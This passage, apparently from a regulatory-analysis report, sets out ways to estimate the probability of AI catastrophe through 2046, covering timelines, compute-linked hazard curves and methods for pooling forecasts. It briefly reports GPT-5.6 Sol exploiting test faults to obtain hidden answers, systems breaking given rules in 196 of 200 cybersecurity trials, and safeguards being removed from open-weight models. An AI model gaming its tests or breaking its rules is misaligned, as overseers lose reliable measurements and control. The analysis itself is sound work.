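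The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts within months. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for an automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep. In November, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, from about 2030 to 2027. He did so mainly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI.

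Outsiders cannot check much of that report because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems handle far shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts suggest, and that the gap is growing. Even thezvi, who shares Lifland's alarm, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

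On the other side, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the last 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, but AI experts underestimated it too. LEAP's dates may therefore be too late, though an 18-month record is weak evidence about the 2040s. LEAP's timeline is still the better starting point for an agency because it covers the whole century and comes from a broad panel. The fast timeline deserves equal prominence in the results because many informed people hold a similar view.

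An agency that uses the AI Futures Project's dates has to adjust them for possible slowdowns. The group decided in August that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, but a regulatory baseline includes any slowdown that companies or governments would impose without the rule. On the fast timeline, a 25 percent chance of a slowdown that pushes arrival past 2046 would lower the probability of arrival before 2047 from 90 to 67.5 percent, and the period probability from 4.5 to 3.4 percent.

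### Whether an early arrival is more dangerous

The calculations so far use the same post-arrival risk, R, for every arrival year. If AI arrives later, researchers have more time to learn how to make it safe, so the risk may be lower. Replacing R with R(a), a separate risk for each arrival year a, accounts for this.

McAleese assumes that the risk from a superintelligence, which he puts at 50 percent for one built in 2022, falls by about one percentage point with each year of safety research. He expects diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems, but he also expects more researchers to join and their work to become more relevant as the systems they study become more like the dangerous ones. He assumes that together these effects make the decline roughly linear, with the risk reaching zero after fifty years.

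Other estimates imply different slopes. One forecaster, writing before 2025, put the risk at 60 percent for an arrival between 2025 and 2030, 50 percent for one between 2040 and 2060, and 45 percent for a later one. LEAP's median forecast of the probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 is 10 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent with slow progress, which implies a steeper drop. If AGI still arrives this century in 80 percent of slow-progress scenarios, the risk once it arrives is 2.5 percent, a quarter of the risk with rapid progress.

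Each of these patterns can be scaled to a century total of 5 percent and combined with LEAP's arrival dates, again with no lag.

| How the post-arrival risk depends on the arrival date | Period probability |
|---|---|
| Same for every date | 2.0% |
| Falls slowly, as the individual forecaster expects | 2.2% |
| Four times as high for arrivals by 2030 as for later ones | 2.6% |
| Falls by one point a year from 50% in 2022 | 3.6% |

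McAleese's line has the largest effect because it falls most steeply, reaching zero in 2072. It puts about four-fifths of the century's risk before the end of 2050, compared with half when the risk is the same for every date. He calls his numbers very uncertain, and nobody has tested them. The gentler slopes are easier to defend and change the result less than the choice of timeline does.

The risk may not fall with time. McAleese notes that it could be raised by war or by a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that lets AI improve very suddenly once someone finds the right method. The individual forecaster worried that if advanced AI arrives later, companies or governments might be less willing to cooperate.

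The slope matters most for a rule that slows AI down. If the post-arrival risk is the same for every arrival date, a one-year delay lowers the period probability on LEAP's timeline from 2.0 to 1.9 percent, but only by moving some of the risk past the end of 2046, when the analysis period ends. An agency that counted this reduction as a benefit would be crediting the rule for risk it only postponed. A delay prevents catastrophes only if people use the extra time to make AI safer.

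### Danger before arrival

AI can also contribute to a catastrophe before it reaches the stated level, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, told an audience in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. According to Mother Jones, most people in AI safety think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

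LEAP's slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, gives a rough idea of the risk from less capable systems. The experts' median in that scenario implies a hazard of about 0.018 percent a year to the end of 2030. If that hazard continued through 2100, it would account for 1.3 of the running example's 5 percentage points and leave 3.7 for the risk that begins when advanced AI arrives.

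On LEAP's timeline with no lag, separating out this early danger lowers the period probability from 2.0 to 1.9 percent. With a ten-year lag, the probability rises from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. If the danger persists at an equal rate after arrival, the probability rises from 0.4 to 0.7 percent, and about half of the total comes from a hazard unrelated to AGI. An analyst who expects a long lag therefore has the most reason to estimate the early danger separately.

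### Combining one group's total with another group's timeline

Analysts will often find an estimate of the century's total catastrophe risk in one survey and a timeline for advanced AI in another. Dividing the total risk by the chance that advanced AI arrives this century always produces a figure for the risk after arrival, but it may be one that neither survey's respondents believe.

Suppose a skeptical group and a worried group hold these views, with no lag:

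| | Skeptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2100 | 40% | 95% |
| Share of those arrivals before 2047 | 25% | 90% |
| Post-arrival risk | 12.5% | 40% |
| Century total | 5% | 38% |
| Period probability | 1.25% | 34% |

Combining the skeptics' 5 percent total with the worried group's timeline gives a period probability of 4.5 percent, but it implies a post-arrival risk of 5.3 percent, less than half of what the skeptics themselves believe. Their total was low partly because they doubted that AGI would arrive. If the analyst assumes that it almost certainly will, the skeptics' view of post-arrival risk implies a century total of 11.9 percent and a period probability of 10.7 percent. The opposite combination, the worried group's total with the skeptics' timeline, implies that 95 percent of arrivals end in catastrophe.

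The summit attendees showed a weak version of this pattern. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher chance of extinction or disempowerment (correlation −0.25). This correlation compares different people, so it does not show that any one attendee thought an early arrival would be more dangerous than a late one.

It is safest to take the catastrophe risk and the arrival forecast from the same respondents. AI Impacts' 2024 survey gives a median risk of 10 percent with no time limit and an even chance that machines can do every task by 2042. If any catastrophe would follow arrival without a lag, and the risk is the same for every arrival date, at least half of the 10 percent falls before 2047, so the probability for the period is at least 5 percent. When no survey has both numbers, the analyst should report the post-arrival risk implied by combining sources, so that readers can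 judge whether it is defensible.

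## Tying the hazard to compute and capability trends

Timelines for advanced AI are opinions, so an analyst may prefer to tie the hazard rate to measurements, either of the computing power (compute) that companies use to train AI systems or of the systems' scores on capability tests. Both have risen quickly for years. If more capable systems are more dangerous, these trends ought to show how fast the danger is growing.

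### A hazard rate that rises with compute

The simplest link makes the hazard rate proportional to a power of compute:

h(t) = h₀ × (C(t) / C₀)^b

C(t) is the compute used in the largest training run in year t, and h₀ and C₀ are the initial hazard rate and compute. The exponent b determines how strongly the hazard rate depends on compute. If b is 0, the hazard rate is constant regardless of compute. If b is 1, doubling compute doubles the hazard rate, and if b is 0.5, doubling the hazard rate takes four times the compute.

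Compute has grown so fast that even a tiny b has large effects. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI (updated November 5, 2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The table applies that growth rate to the running example, keeping the total probability for 2027 to 2100 at 5 percent.

| b | Time for the hazard to double | Share of the cumulative hazard in 2027–2046 | Period probability |
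|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 27% | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 43 years | 17% | 0.85% |
| 0.05 | 8.6 years | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 0.086 | 5 years | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 5.2 months | Practically none | Practically zero |

No company could sustain this growth until 2100, since twenty years of it would multiply compute by about 95 trillion. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact growth rate.

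Analysts can't yet estimate b from data, because they would need catastrophes at different levels of compute, and there have been none. The uneventful record doesn't help much either. If the hazard rate today is 0.069 percent a year, the chance of no catastrophe since 2020 was about 99.6 percent if b is 0 and above 99.9 percent if b is 1. Smaller accidents are more common, but the number of people who use AI and report its failures has grown along with compute, and the b for fraud or software errors need not match the b for mass death.

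An analyst could instead estimate b from forecasts. If compute grows fivefold a year, the rise in the XPT experts' extinction hazard after 2030 implies a b of about 0.14. LEAP's slow-progress forecasts imply about 0.05, and its rapid-progress forecasts imply roughly zero. But nobody asked these forecasters about compute. All three sets of rates also fall after 2050, whereas a positive b would make the hazard rise as long as compute keeps growing.

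A capability index can replace compute in the formula, but its zero is usually arbitrary. Suppose the best system's score rises from 150 to 164, a ratio of 1.09. If the index's publisher subtracted 100 from every score, the ratio would be 1.28, and the same b would give a larger rise in the hazard even though AI had not changed. An exponential link avoids this problem because it uses only the difference in points:

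h(t) = h₀ × exp(c × (I(t) − I₀))

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A hazard that doubles every five years therefore doubles every 70 points, which makes c about 0.01.

The exponential link still requires a one-point gain to represent the same increase in capability anywhere on the index. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. If so, an estimate of b or c holds only for the index used to produce it, and perhaps only for the range of scores that index has covered so far.

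### Why a steeper rise leaves less risk before 2047

In the table, a steeper rise in the hazard gives a lower probability of catastrophe over the next twenty years. This may look backward to someone who expects a high risk in that period because AI is becoming more dangerous every year. But the forecast fixes the total, so any hazard that the trend adds to the 2080s must be subtracted from earlier years.

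If the hazard rate never falls, the first 20 of the 74 years to 2100 account for at most 20/74, or 27 percent, of the cumulative hazard. Let m be the hazard rate at the end of 2046. The rate is at most m during the first 20 years and at least m during the last 54, so the cumulative hazard is at most 20m in the first period and at least 54m in the second. The first period's hazard is therefore at most 20/54 of the second's and at most 20/74 of the total.

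In the running example, the limit is the constant-rate period probability of 1.38 percent. No curve that never falls can give more.

A rate that doubles every five years through 2100 is far from the limit. It starts at about one in four million a year and ends at 0.7 percent a year, and only 0.05 percent of the cumulative hazard falls in the analysis period. If the rate doubles every five years until the end of 2046 and then stays flat, that share is 11 percent and the period probability is 0.57 percent, less than half the constant-rate figure.

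A rising trend can raise the near-term estimate if the analyst anchors the early rate to separate evidence or lets the rate fall later. For example, if the rate in 2027 is the 0.018 percent a year implied by LEAP's slow-progress forecasts, and it doubles every five years until the end of 2046, the probability over the whole period is 1.9 percent.

This anchor conflicts with the 5 percent total unless the danger later recedes. The rate reaches 0.29 percent a year by the end of 2046. If it stayed there, the total probability through 2100 would be 16 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, the rate after 2046 has to average about 0.06 percent a year, a drop of four-fifths. The analyst must either abandon the long-range forecast or explain why the danger would fall. The expert forecasts from the XPT and LEAP are compatible with a fall but do not establish its cause.

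### Davidson's trials

The proportional link ties the hazard to the level of compute, whereas Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, ties the arrival of AGI to the growth of compute. In one version of his method, each 1 percent increase in the compute used for the largest training run counts as a trial, with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. An increase from 100 units to 101 is therefore one trial, as is an increase from 1 million to 1.01 million.

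Davidson starts with a first-trial probability, f, which is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Each failure then lowers his estimate for the next trial. In his usual setup, the chance of success after n failures is:

1 / (1/f + n)

If f is 1/100, for example, the chance after 100 failures is 1/200. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule of succession sets f at one half. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, absurdly, the scientists who founded AI research at Dartmouth in 1956 should then have given a 91 percent chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson looks at how often ambitious technologies succeed and chooses a central value of 1/300 when a trial is a calendar year. That gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020.

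To get a first-trial probability for compute, Davidson defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI, then estimates how many doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of that work. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition 44-fold over seven years, during which total research effort roughly doubled. A 44-fold saving is about 5.5 doublings of compute, which Davidson rounds to five. This gives a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run that year costs $100 million, and 13 percent if it costs $100 billion. After adding other ways of choosing the first-trial probability, his central estimates are 15 percent for compute trials, 8 percent for research trials, and 8 percent for all the methods together.

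Training compute has grown faster than Davidson's $100 million case assumed, which was about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, nearly 1,700 times as many as the 2020 model GPT-3. Most of the trials he expected by 2036 in that case have therefore already taken place.

An f of about 1 in 6,200 reproduces Davidson's 7 and 13 percent, so an analyst can use it to bring his method up to date. If compute grows fivefold a year, there are 162 trials a year, which gives a 1.4 percent chance of AGI in the first year, starting from Grok 4's compute. If spending stopped rising and compute grew only through better chips, at about 49 percent a year, there would be 40 trials a year and the chance would fall to 0.4 percent. Because compute would still be rising, the proportional link would raise the hazard even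 as Davidson's method lowered it.

A slowdown therefore moves Davidson's probability toward the early years. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year through 2030 and by 49 percent a year after that. About 44 percent of this century's chance of AGI then comes before 2047. With no lag between AGI and catastrophe, and the same post-arrival risk for every arrival date, the running example's period probability is 2.2 percent, or 2.7 percent if fivefold growth lasts through 2035. Both figures exceed the 1.38 percent limit because the yearly chance falls over time.

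But Davidson's method gives a low chance that AGI arrives at all. In the first of these cases, that chance is 24 percent by 2100, so a 5 percent total risk implies a post-arrival risk of 21 percent, more than three times the figure from LEAP's timeline.

The method also leaves out evidence about how close current systems are to AGI. When Epoch AI explained the method in 2022, it listed this omission as a reason to think the near-term estimates were too high, because AI systems then fell far short of AGI. The omission now probably makes the estimates too low. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realized, and that he now expects full automation of that research much sooner. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will limit what automated researchers can do.

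### State hazard and step hazard

Davidson's trials attach a risk to each advance in AI, while the proportional link attaches a risk to each year spent at a given level. The economist Li Gan uses both in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), calling the danger of operating a system at a given capability level "state hazard" and the danger of moving to a more capable system "step hazard". The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard builds up over time, while step hazard builds up with progress, however long that takes.

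Suppose that operating today's systems carries a 0.1 percent risk each month and that the move to the next generation carries a 2 percent risk. If the move takes ten months, the total risk is about 3 percent. If it takes twenty, the accumulated risk from operating today's systems doubles to about 2 percent, and the total rises to about 4 percent. In this example, slower progress increases the total risk unless people use the extra months to make the systems safer.

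Gan's formula includes that possibility:

Hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

F is the capability of the most advanced AI systems. It runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. dF/dt is how fast F rises. The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, and the second is the step hazard. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

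To put numbers in the formula, Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which progress from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI. He scales the hazard to match that probability, which requires a cumulative hazard of 1.386. He also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range. Because AI speeds up its own development in the model, that second half lasts only the final three months. The hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end.

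These numbers are scenario inputs. Gan writes that "they are not estimates," and the concentration of danger in the last three months follows from his assumptions about capability and speed. The benefit of safety research is also an assumption. In the model, a month of it at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan chose that value to match another judgment in the worked example, that strict government limits on risk, represented as a twelve-month pause at the start, would lower the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Nobody has directly measured the effect of safety research on the hazard.

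*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25 percent. An agency can use the shape with any total, including the 6.25 percent post-arrival risk implied by LEAP's timeline and the running example.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe over the 18 months | Cumulative hazard | Chance in months 1–12 | Chance in months 13–18, if none before |
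|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.386 | 14.6% | 70.7% |
| 25% | 0.288 | 3.2% | 22.5% |
| 6.25% | 0.065 | 0.7% | 5.6% |

In a twenty-year analysis, the start date of the 18-month period matters much more than how the risk is distributed within it. An agency unsure of that date can use the arrival formula, with automated software engineering as the arrival and the 18 months as the lag. Because the lag is short, the results will be close to those for a catastrophe in the year of arrival.

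Gan's hazard rate rises about 250-fold, but his model doesn't push the danger beyond 2046 as the compute formula did, because he assumes that the danger ends when F reaches 1. He reasons that a highly capable AI that people still control could help them keep later systems safe. In the 75 percent case, half of the final rate of 1.2 a month is state hazard. If that half persisted after the 18 months, and safety research continued to remove 8.3 percent of it a month, it would add about 7 to the cumulative hazard and make a catastrophe almost certain.

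### Current trends and their limits

An agency that wants to anchor a hazard curve to recent progress can choose among several measures, and one of the best known is METR's 50 percent time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to the AI system's successes and failures.

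| Measure | Recent growth |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | Fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold) |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023 |
| Computing power of the largest data center | Doubling every seven months since August 2024 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for systems without step-by-step reasoning |
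| METR's 50 percent time horizon | Doubling every seven months from 2019 to early 2025; more recently every four months |

The seven-month figure comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found signs of acceleration after 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If an agency uses the time horizon as C in the proportional link and the hazard doubles every five years, b would be 0.12 with the seven-month doubling time and 0.07 with the four-month one.

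METR's tasks have become too easy for the best systems, and METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used until the autumn. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, progress was still exponential on some work that a computer can check, but the systems did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

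Cheating also distorts the scores. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the system sometimes exploited faults in the test to obtain hidden answers. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

Tests of well-defined tasks may also exaggerate how quickly AI is improving at ordinary work, as Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. This is a good reason to doubt that time horizons track usefulness, but a weaker reason to doubt that they track danger, because an attacker may need an AI system to succeed only once.

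Public measures can miss progress as well as exaggerate it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress at the company had doubled in speed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the range around that estimate is 1.3 to 3 times, and the evidence includes three internal models more capable than any the public has seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that public models alone could support the view that, apart from one jump, the pace had barely changed.

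80,000 Hours reports that METR also ruled out extra compute as the cause of the acceleration. If that is correct, compute is a poor proxy for capability just when capability is growing fastest. But METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted can be interpreted in several ways.

### What could slow the growth

The physical trends are easiest to project a few years ahead. A data center that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so projects now under construction give a fair idea of capacity in 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, about two and a half times that of today's largest data center. Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030, but that covers only the first four years of the analysis period.

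Several constraints could slow compute growth after that. Training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that they could reach a year around 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI considers runs longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

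Chip supply could slow compute growth further. The leading AI companies have been expanding their compute faster than the world's total supply of chips has grown, which they can do only while other users still hold a large share. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the companies' growth may depend much more directly on total chip production. New capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year. This rate may also be declining, but Epoch AI does not find the decline statistically significant, and it may reflect a pause before the next generation of chips.

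Money also limits compute growth. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate the cost of a training run would grow from $1 billion today to more than the annual output of the United States within nine years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The companies can borrow to spend more, but they can't keep increasing spending at the same pace for twenty years.

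The effect of a slowdown in compute growth on an agency's hazard estimate depends on what the agency holds fixed. If it fixes the present hazard, a slowdown lowers the hazard in later years compared with an extrapolation of the trend. In the proportional link with b at 0.086, for example, the hazard doubles every five years if compute grows fivefold a year, but every twenty years if compute grows 49 percent a year. If the agency instead fixes the total risk to 2100, slower growth flattens the curve and puts more of the risk before 2047.

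### Whether capability predicts harm

These methods assume that more capable AI is more dangerous. LEAP's experts appear to agree, since they expect a much higher chance of catastrophe if AI progresses quickly. Some capability is certainly necessary, because an AI system can't help anyone release a dangerous virus if it can't help design one. But the hazard need not rise with capability. Airliners became larger, faster and far more numerous over the past half century, while the chance of a fatal crash on any one flight fell.

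Safeguards can keep users from reaching a system's full capabilities. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a test of long, realistic work tasks. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reports that the firm found safety filters had lowered the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra came third overall, but first when the firm left out the three areas in which the filters were active. A score measured with filters on understates what the system could do if someone got around them, though most users would get less from the system than an unfiltered score suggests.

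The protection may not last long, because some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify to remove the safeguards. In an October 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight models matched the cyber capability of the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. For cyberattacks, safeguards on closed models might therefore delay the danger by only about half a year, too little to change an annual analysis much. The delay is still valuable if defenders use the better closed models to find and repair weaknesses during that time. Defenses against a biological attack, such as new vaccines, could take longer to prepare.

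Filters on users' requests do less to stop a system that pursues goals its developers never intended. The danger from such a system depends on its behavior as well as its capability. Tamindir reports that in SemiAnalysis's alignment tests, AI systems broke at least one rule they had been given in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. To choose b, an analyst would need to know whether behavior gets better or worse as capability grows, and one round of tests cannot show that.

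In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers the final hazard rate in the full-speed scenario from 5.6 to 1.2 a month, but the rate still rises steeply because capability grows faster than protection. If protection grew as fast as capability, the hazard rate would be constant. If it grew faster, the rate would fall, and more than 27 percent of the century's hazard would come before 2047.

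## Combining forecasters who disagree

The methods so far turn one forecast into one hazard curve. A survey collects dozens of forecasts, and the respondents may disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. The analyst has to combine these forecasts into one estimate of a rule's benefits, and the result depends on at what stage the analyst combines them and which kind of average the analyst uses.

### Converting before or after averaging

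Suppose one forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe from 2027 through 2100, another gives 1 percent, and both expect a constant hazard rate. The first forecaster's hazard rate is 0.94 percent a year, and the second's is 0.014 percent. Their probabilities of catastrophe from 2027 through 2046 are 17.1 and 0.27 percent, which average 8.7 percent.

An analyst who averages the two forecasts for 2100 before converting them to a hazard rate starts with 25.5 percent. A constant hazard rate then gives a probability of only 7.6 percent for the period.

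The table also includes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 50 percent is 1 to 1 and 1 percent is 1 to 99. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which here gives odds of about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9.1 percent. The benefits are undiscounted and use the running example's rule and $10 trillion loss. They come from comparing the period probability with and without the rule, because 50 percent is too high for the simpler benefit formula.

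| Method | Period probability | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Convert each forecast, then take the mean | 8.7% | $80 billion |
| Take the mean, then convert | 7.6% | $74 billion |
| Take the mean of the two hazard rates and hold it constant | 9.1% | $87 billion |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds, then convert | 2.6% | $25 billion |
| Convert each forecast, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% | $24 billion |

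If the analyst gives both forecasters equal weight, the rule's expected benefit is $80 billion, the mean of the $157 billion it is worth if the high forecaster is right and the $2.7 billion it is worth if the low one is. Averaging the two forecasters' hazard rates and holding that mean constant overstates the benefit, because it implies a 29.6 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, while the forecasts average 25.5 percent.

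When every forecast is low, it hardly matters whether an analyst averages the forecasts before or after converting them. For forecasts of 5 and 1 percent, the period probability is 0.82 percent either way. The order matters much more when forecasters disagree about timing. If the forecasts were 50 and 1 percent, and the forecaster who gave 50 percent expected all of the danger before 2047, converting first would give a period probability of 25.1 percent. Averaging first and assuming a constant rate would give 7.6 percent.

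### Why the pooled rate falls

Neither forecaster expects the hazard rate to change, but the rate for the two combined falls from 0.48 percent a year at the start of 2027 to 0.43 percent at the end of 2046 and 0.32 percent at the end of 2100. If S₁(t) and S₂(t) are the two forecasters' chances of reaching time t without a catastrophe, and they start with equal weights, the pooled rate is:

h(t) = w(t) × h₁ + [1 − w(t)] × h₂

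w(t) = S₁(t) / [S₁(t) + S₂(t)]

The high forecaster gives an 83 percent chance of getting through 2046 without a catastrophe, and the low forecaster gives 99.7 percent. Getting through is therefore evidence for the low forecaster, whose weight rises from 50 to 55 percent by then and to 66 percent by the end of 2100. (An analyst who rebases a panel's old forecasts to a rule's start date should update the weights in the same way.)

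Medical statisticians know this effect as frailty, meaning unmeasured differences in people's risk. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, give an example in which half the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor. Carriers have a constant hazard rate of 0.5 and the others a constant 0.1, so the group starts at 0.3. By time 5, only 21 of the 173 survivors are carriers, and the group's rate has fallen to about 0.15 even though no patient's own rate has changed. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, suggest that the same thing may explain why released prisoners seem less likely to reoffend over time. Those most likely to reoffend do so early, which leaves a group that was always less likely to.

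The falling pooled rate for AI describes what an undecided analyst should believe as years pass without a catastrophe. It is likewise not a prediction that AI will become safer, and both forecasters would reject that reading.

The effect also makes a rule look weaker over time. In the medical example, the treatment halves every patient's hazard rate, but by time 5 the treated group's rate is about 0.7 times the untreated group's, because the treatment has kept more carriers alive. A rule that cuts both AI forecasters' rates by 10 percent cuts the pooled rate by only 9 percent at the end of 2046 and 6 percent at the end of 2100. An analyst who took a full 10 percent off the pooled curve would calculate a benefit of $83 billion instead of the correct $80 billion. Calculating the benefit separately for each forecaster avoids the error.

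Economists have found the same pattern in discount rates. Cropper, Arrow and colleagues (2014), in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?*, explain that if future rates are uncertain but positively correlated, the equivalent certain rate declines over time. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 3 or 7 percent forever. Averaging the two discount factors gives an effective rate of 5 percent for a loss one year away but 3.9 percent for a loss 74 years away, because at 7 percent the distant loss is discounted to almost nothing, so the 3 percent case supplies nearly all of the average. The thirteen economists thought US regulatory agencies should seriously consider declining rates. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 keeps its two rates separate instead of averaging them.

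Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, notes that someone who might lose a promised reward at a known, constant hazard rate should discount it at a constant rate, but that people in experiments discount as if the hazard fell with the length of the wait. Someone unsure which of two constant hazards applied would also discount as if the hazard fell over time.

### Mean, median or geometric mean

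In the two-forecaster example, changing the order alters the benefit by less than a tenth, while switching to the geometric mean cuts it by more than two-thirds.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for taking the ordinary mean of experts' probabilities instead of averaging their log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. If one expert is right and the analyst has no idea which, the ordinary mean is the correct probability. For example, if a coin toss decided whether the world had a 50 percent or a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the overall chance would be 25.5 percent. Averaging the log odds would give 9.1 percent.

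The mean also limits how far one forecaster can lower the combined estimate. If the low forecaster changed from 1 percent to one in a billion, the mean would fall from 25.5 to 25 percent. The geometric mean would fall from 9.1 to 0.003 percent, and the rule's estimated benefit would drop almost to zero, even though the other forecaster still put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent.

Another objection is that probabilities pooled by geometric mean don't add up correctly. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50 percent to a different event and 25 percent to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5 percent, for a total of about 97 percent. The same problem arises with annual forecasts. Pooling the two forecasters' chances for each year and adding the results gives 7.1 percent by 2100, while pooling their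 totals gives 9.1 percent. Rescaling the yearly figures so that they and the chance of no catastrophe total 100 percent brings the sum back to 9.1 percent, with 2.8 percent in the analysis period.

The main argument for the geometric mean is that it forecasts well. Replies to the essay report that the geometric mean and the median consistently beat the arithmetic mean on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. One reply offers an explanation, tested in a simulation where experts look at the same developing evidence at different times. The experts who look last know the most and tend to give the most extreme answers, which have more influence on the geometric mean than on the arithmetic mean.

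This is good evidence about ordinary questions but much weaker evidence about catastrophes because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, accuracy scores barely distinguish a forecast of 1 percent from a forecast of one in a million. An agency's benefit estimate would be 10,000 times larger under the first forecast than under the second.

The mean also has a serious weakness, because a single careless high answer can dominate it. Another reply gives the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, where nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. The geometric mean is about one in 20 million, and the median is one in 100 million. An analyst knows enough about lotteries to throw out the tenth answer, but an outlier among AI forecasters might be careless or might be the only one who understands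 the danger.

A few careless answers barely move the median, but when a panel is split, adding one forecaster can move it a lot. If one forecaster says 1 percent and another says 50 percent, the median and the mean are both 25.5 percent. Adding a third who says 1 percent lowers the median to 1 percent but the mean only to 17.3 percent. The median also doesn't reflect how high the answers above it are. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, every respondent above the median could have answered 100 percent without changing it.

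How to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they are making noisy estimates from the same evidence, a geometric mean or median may get closer to what the evidence supports. If they hold different theories of what AI will do, and one theory is roughly right, the agency should calculate the benefit under each theory and take the arithmetic mean. An expected benefit is an average over ways the world might be, so the arithmetic mean is the better default, provided the analyst checks the highest forecasts for mistakes.

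### The dispute over "'Dissolving' AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaking foundation, models a catastrophe from out-of-control AI as six steps that must all happen. One step is that safe AI proves much harder to build than unsafe AI that still looks attractive to deploy. Another is that a misbehaving system gains enough power to disempower humanity.

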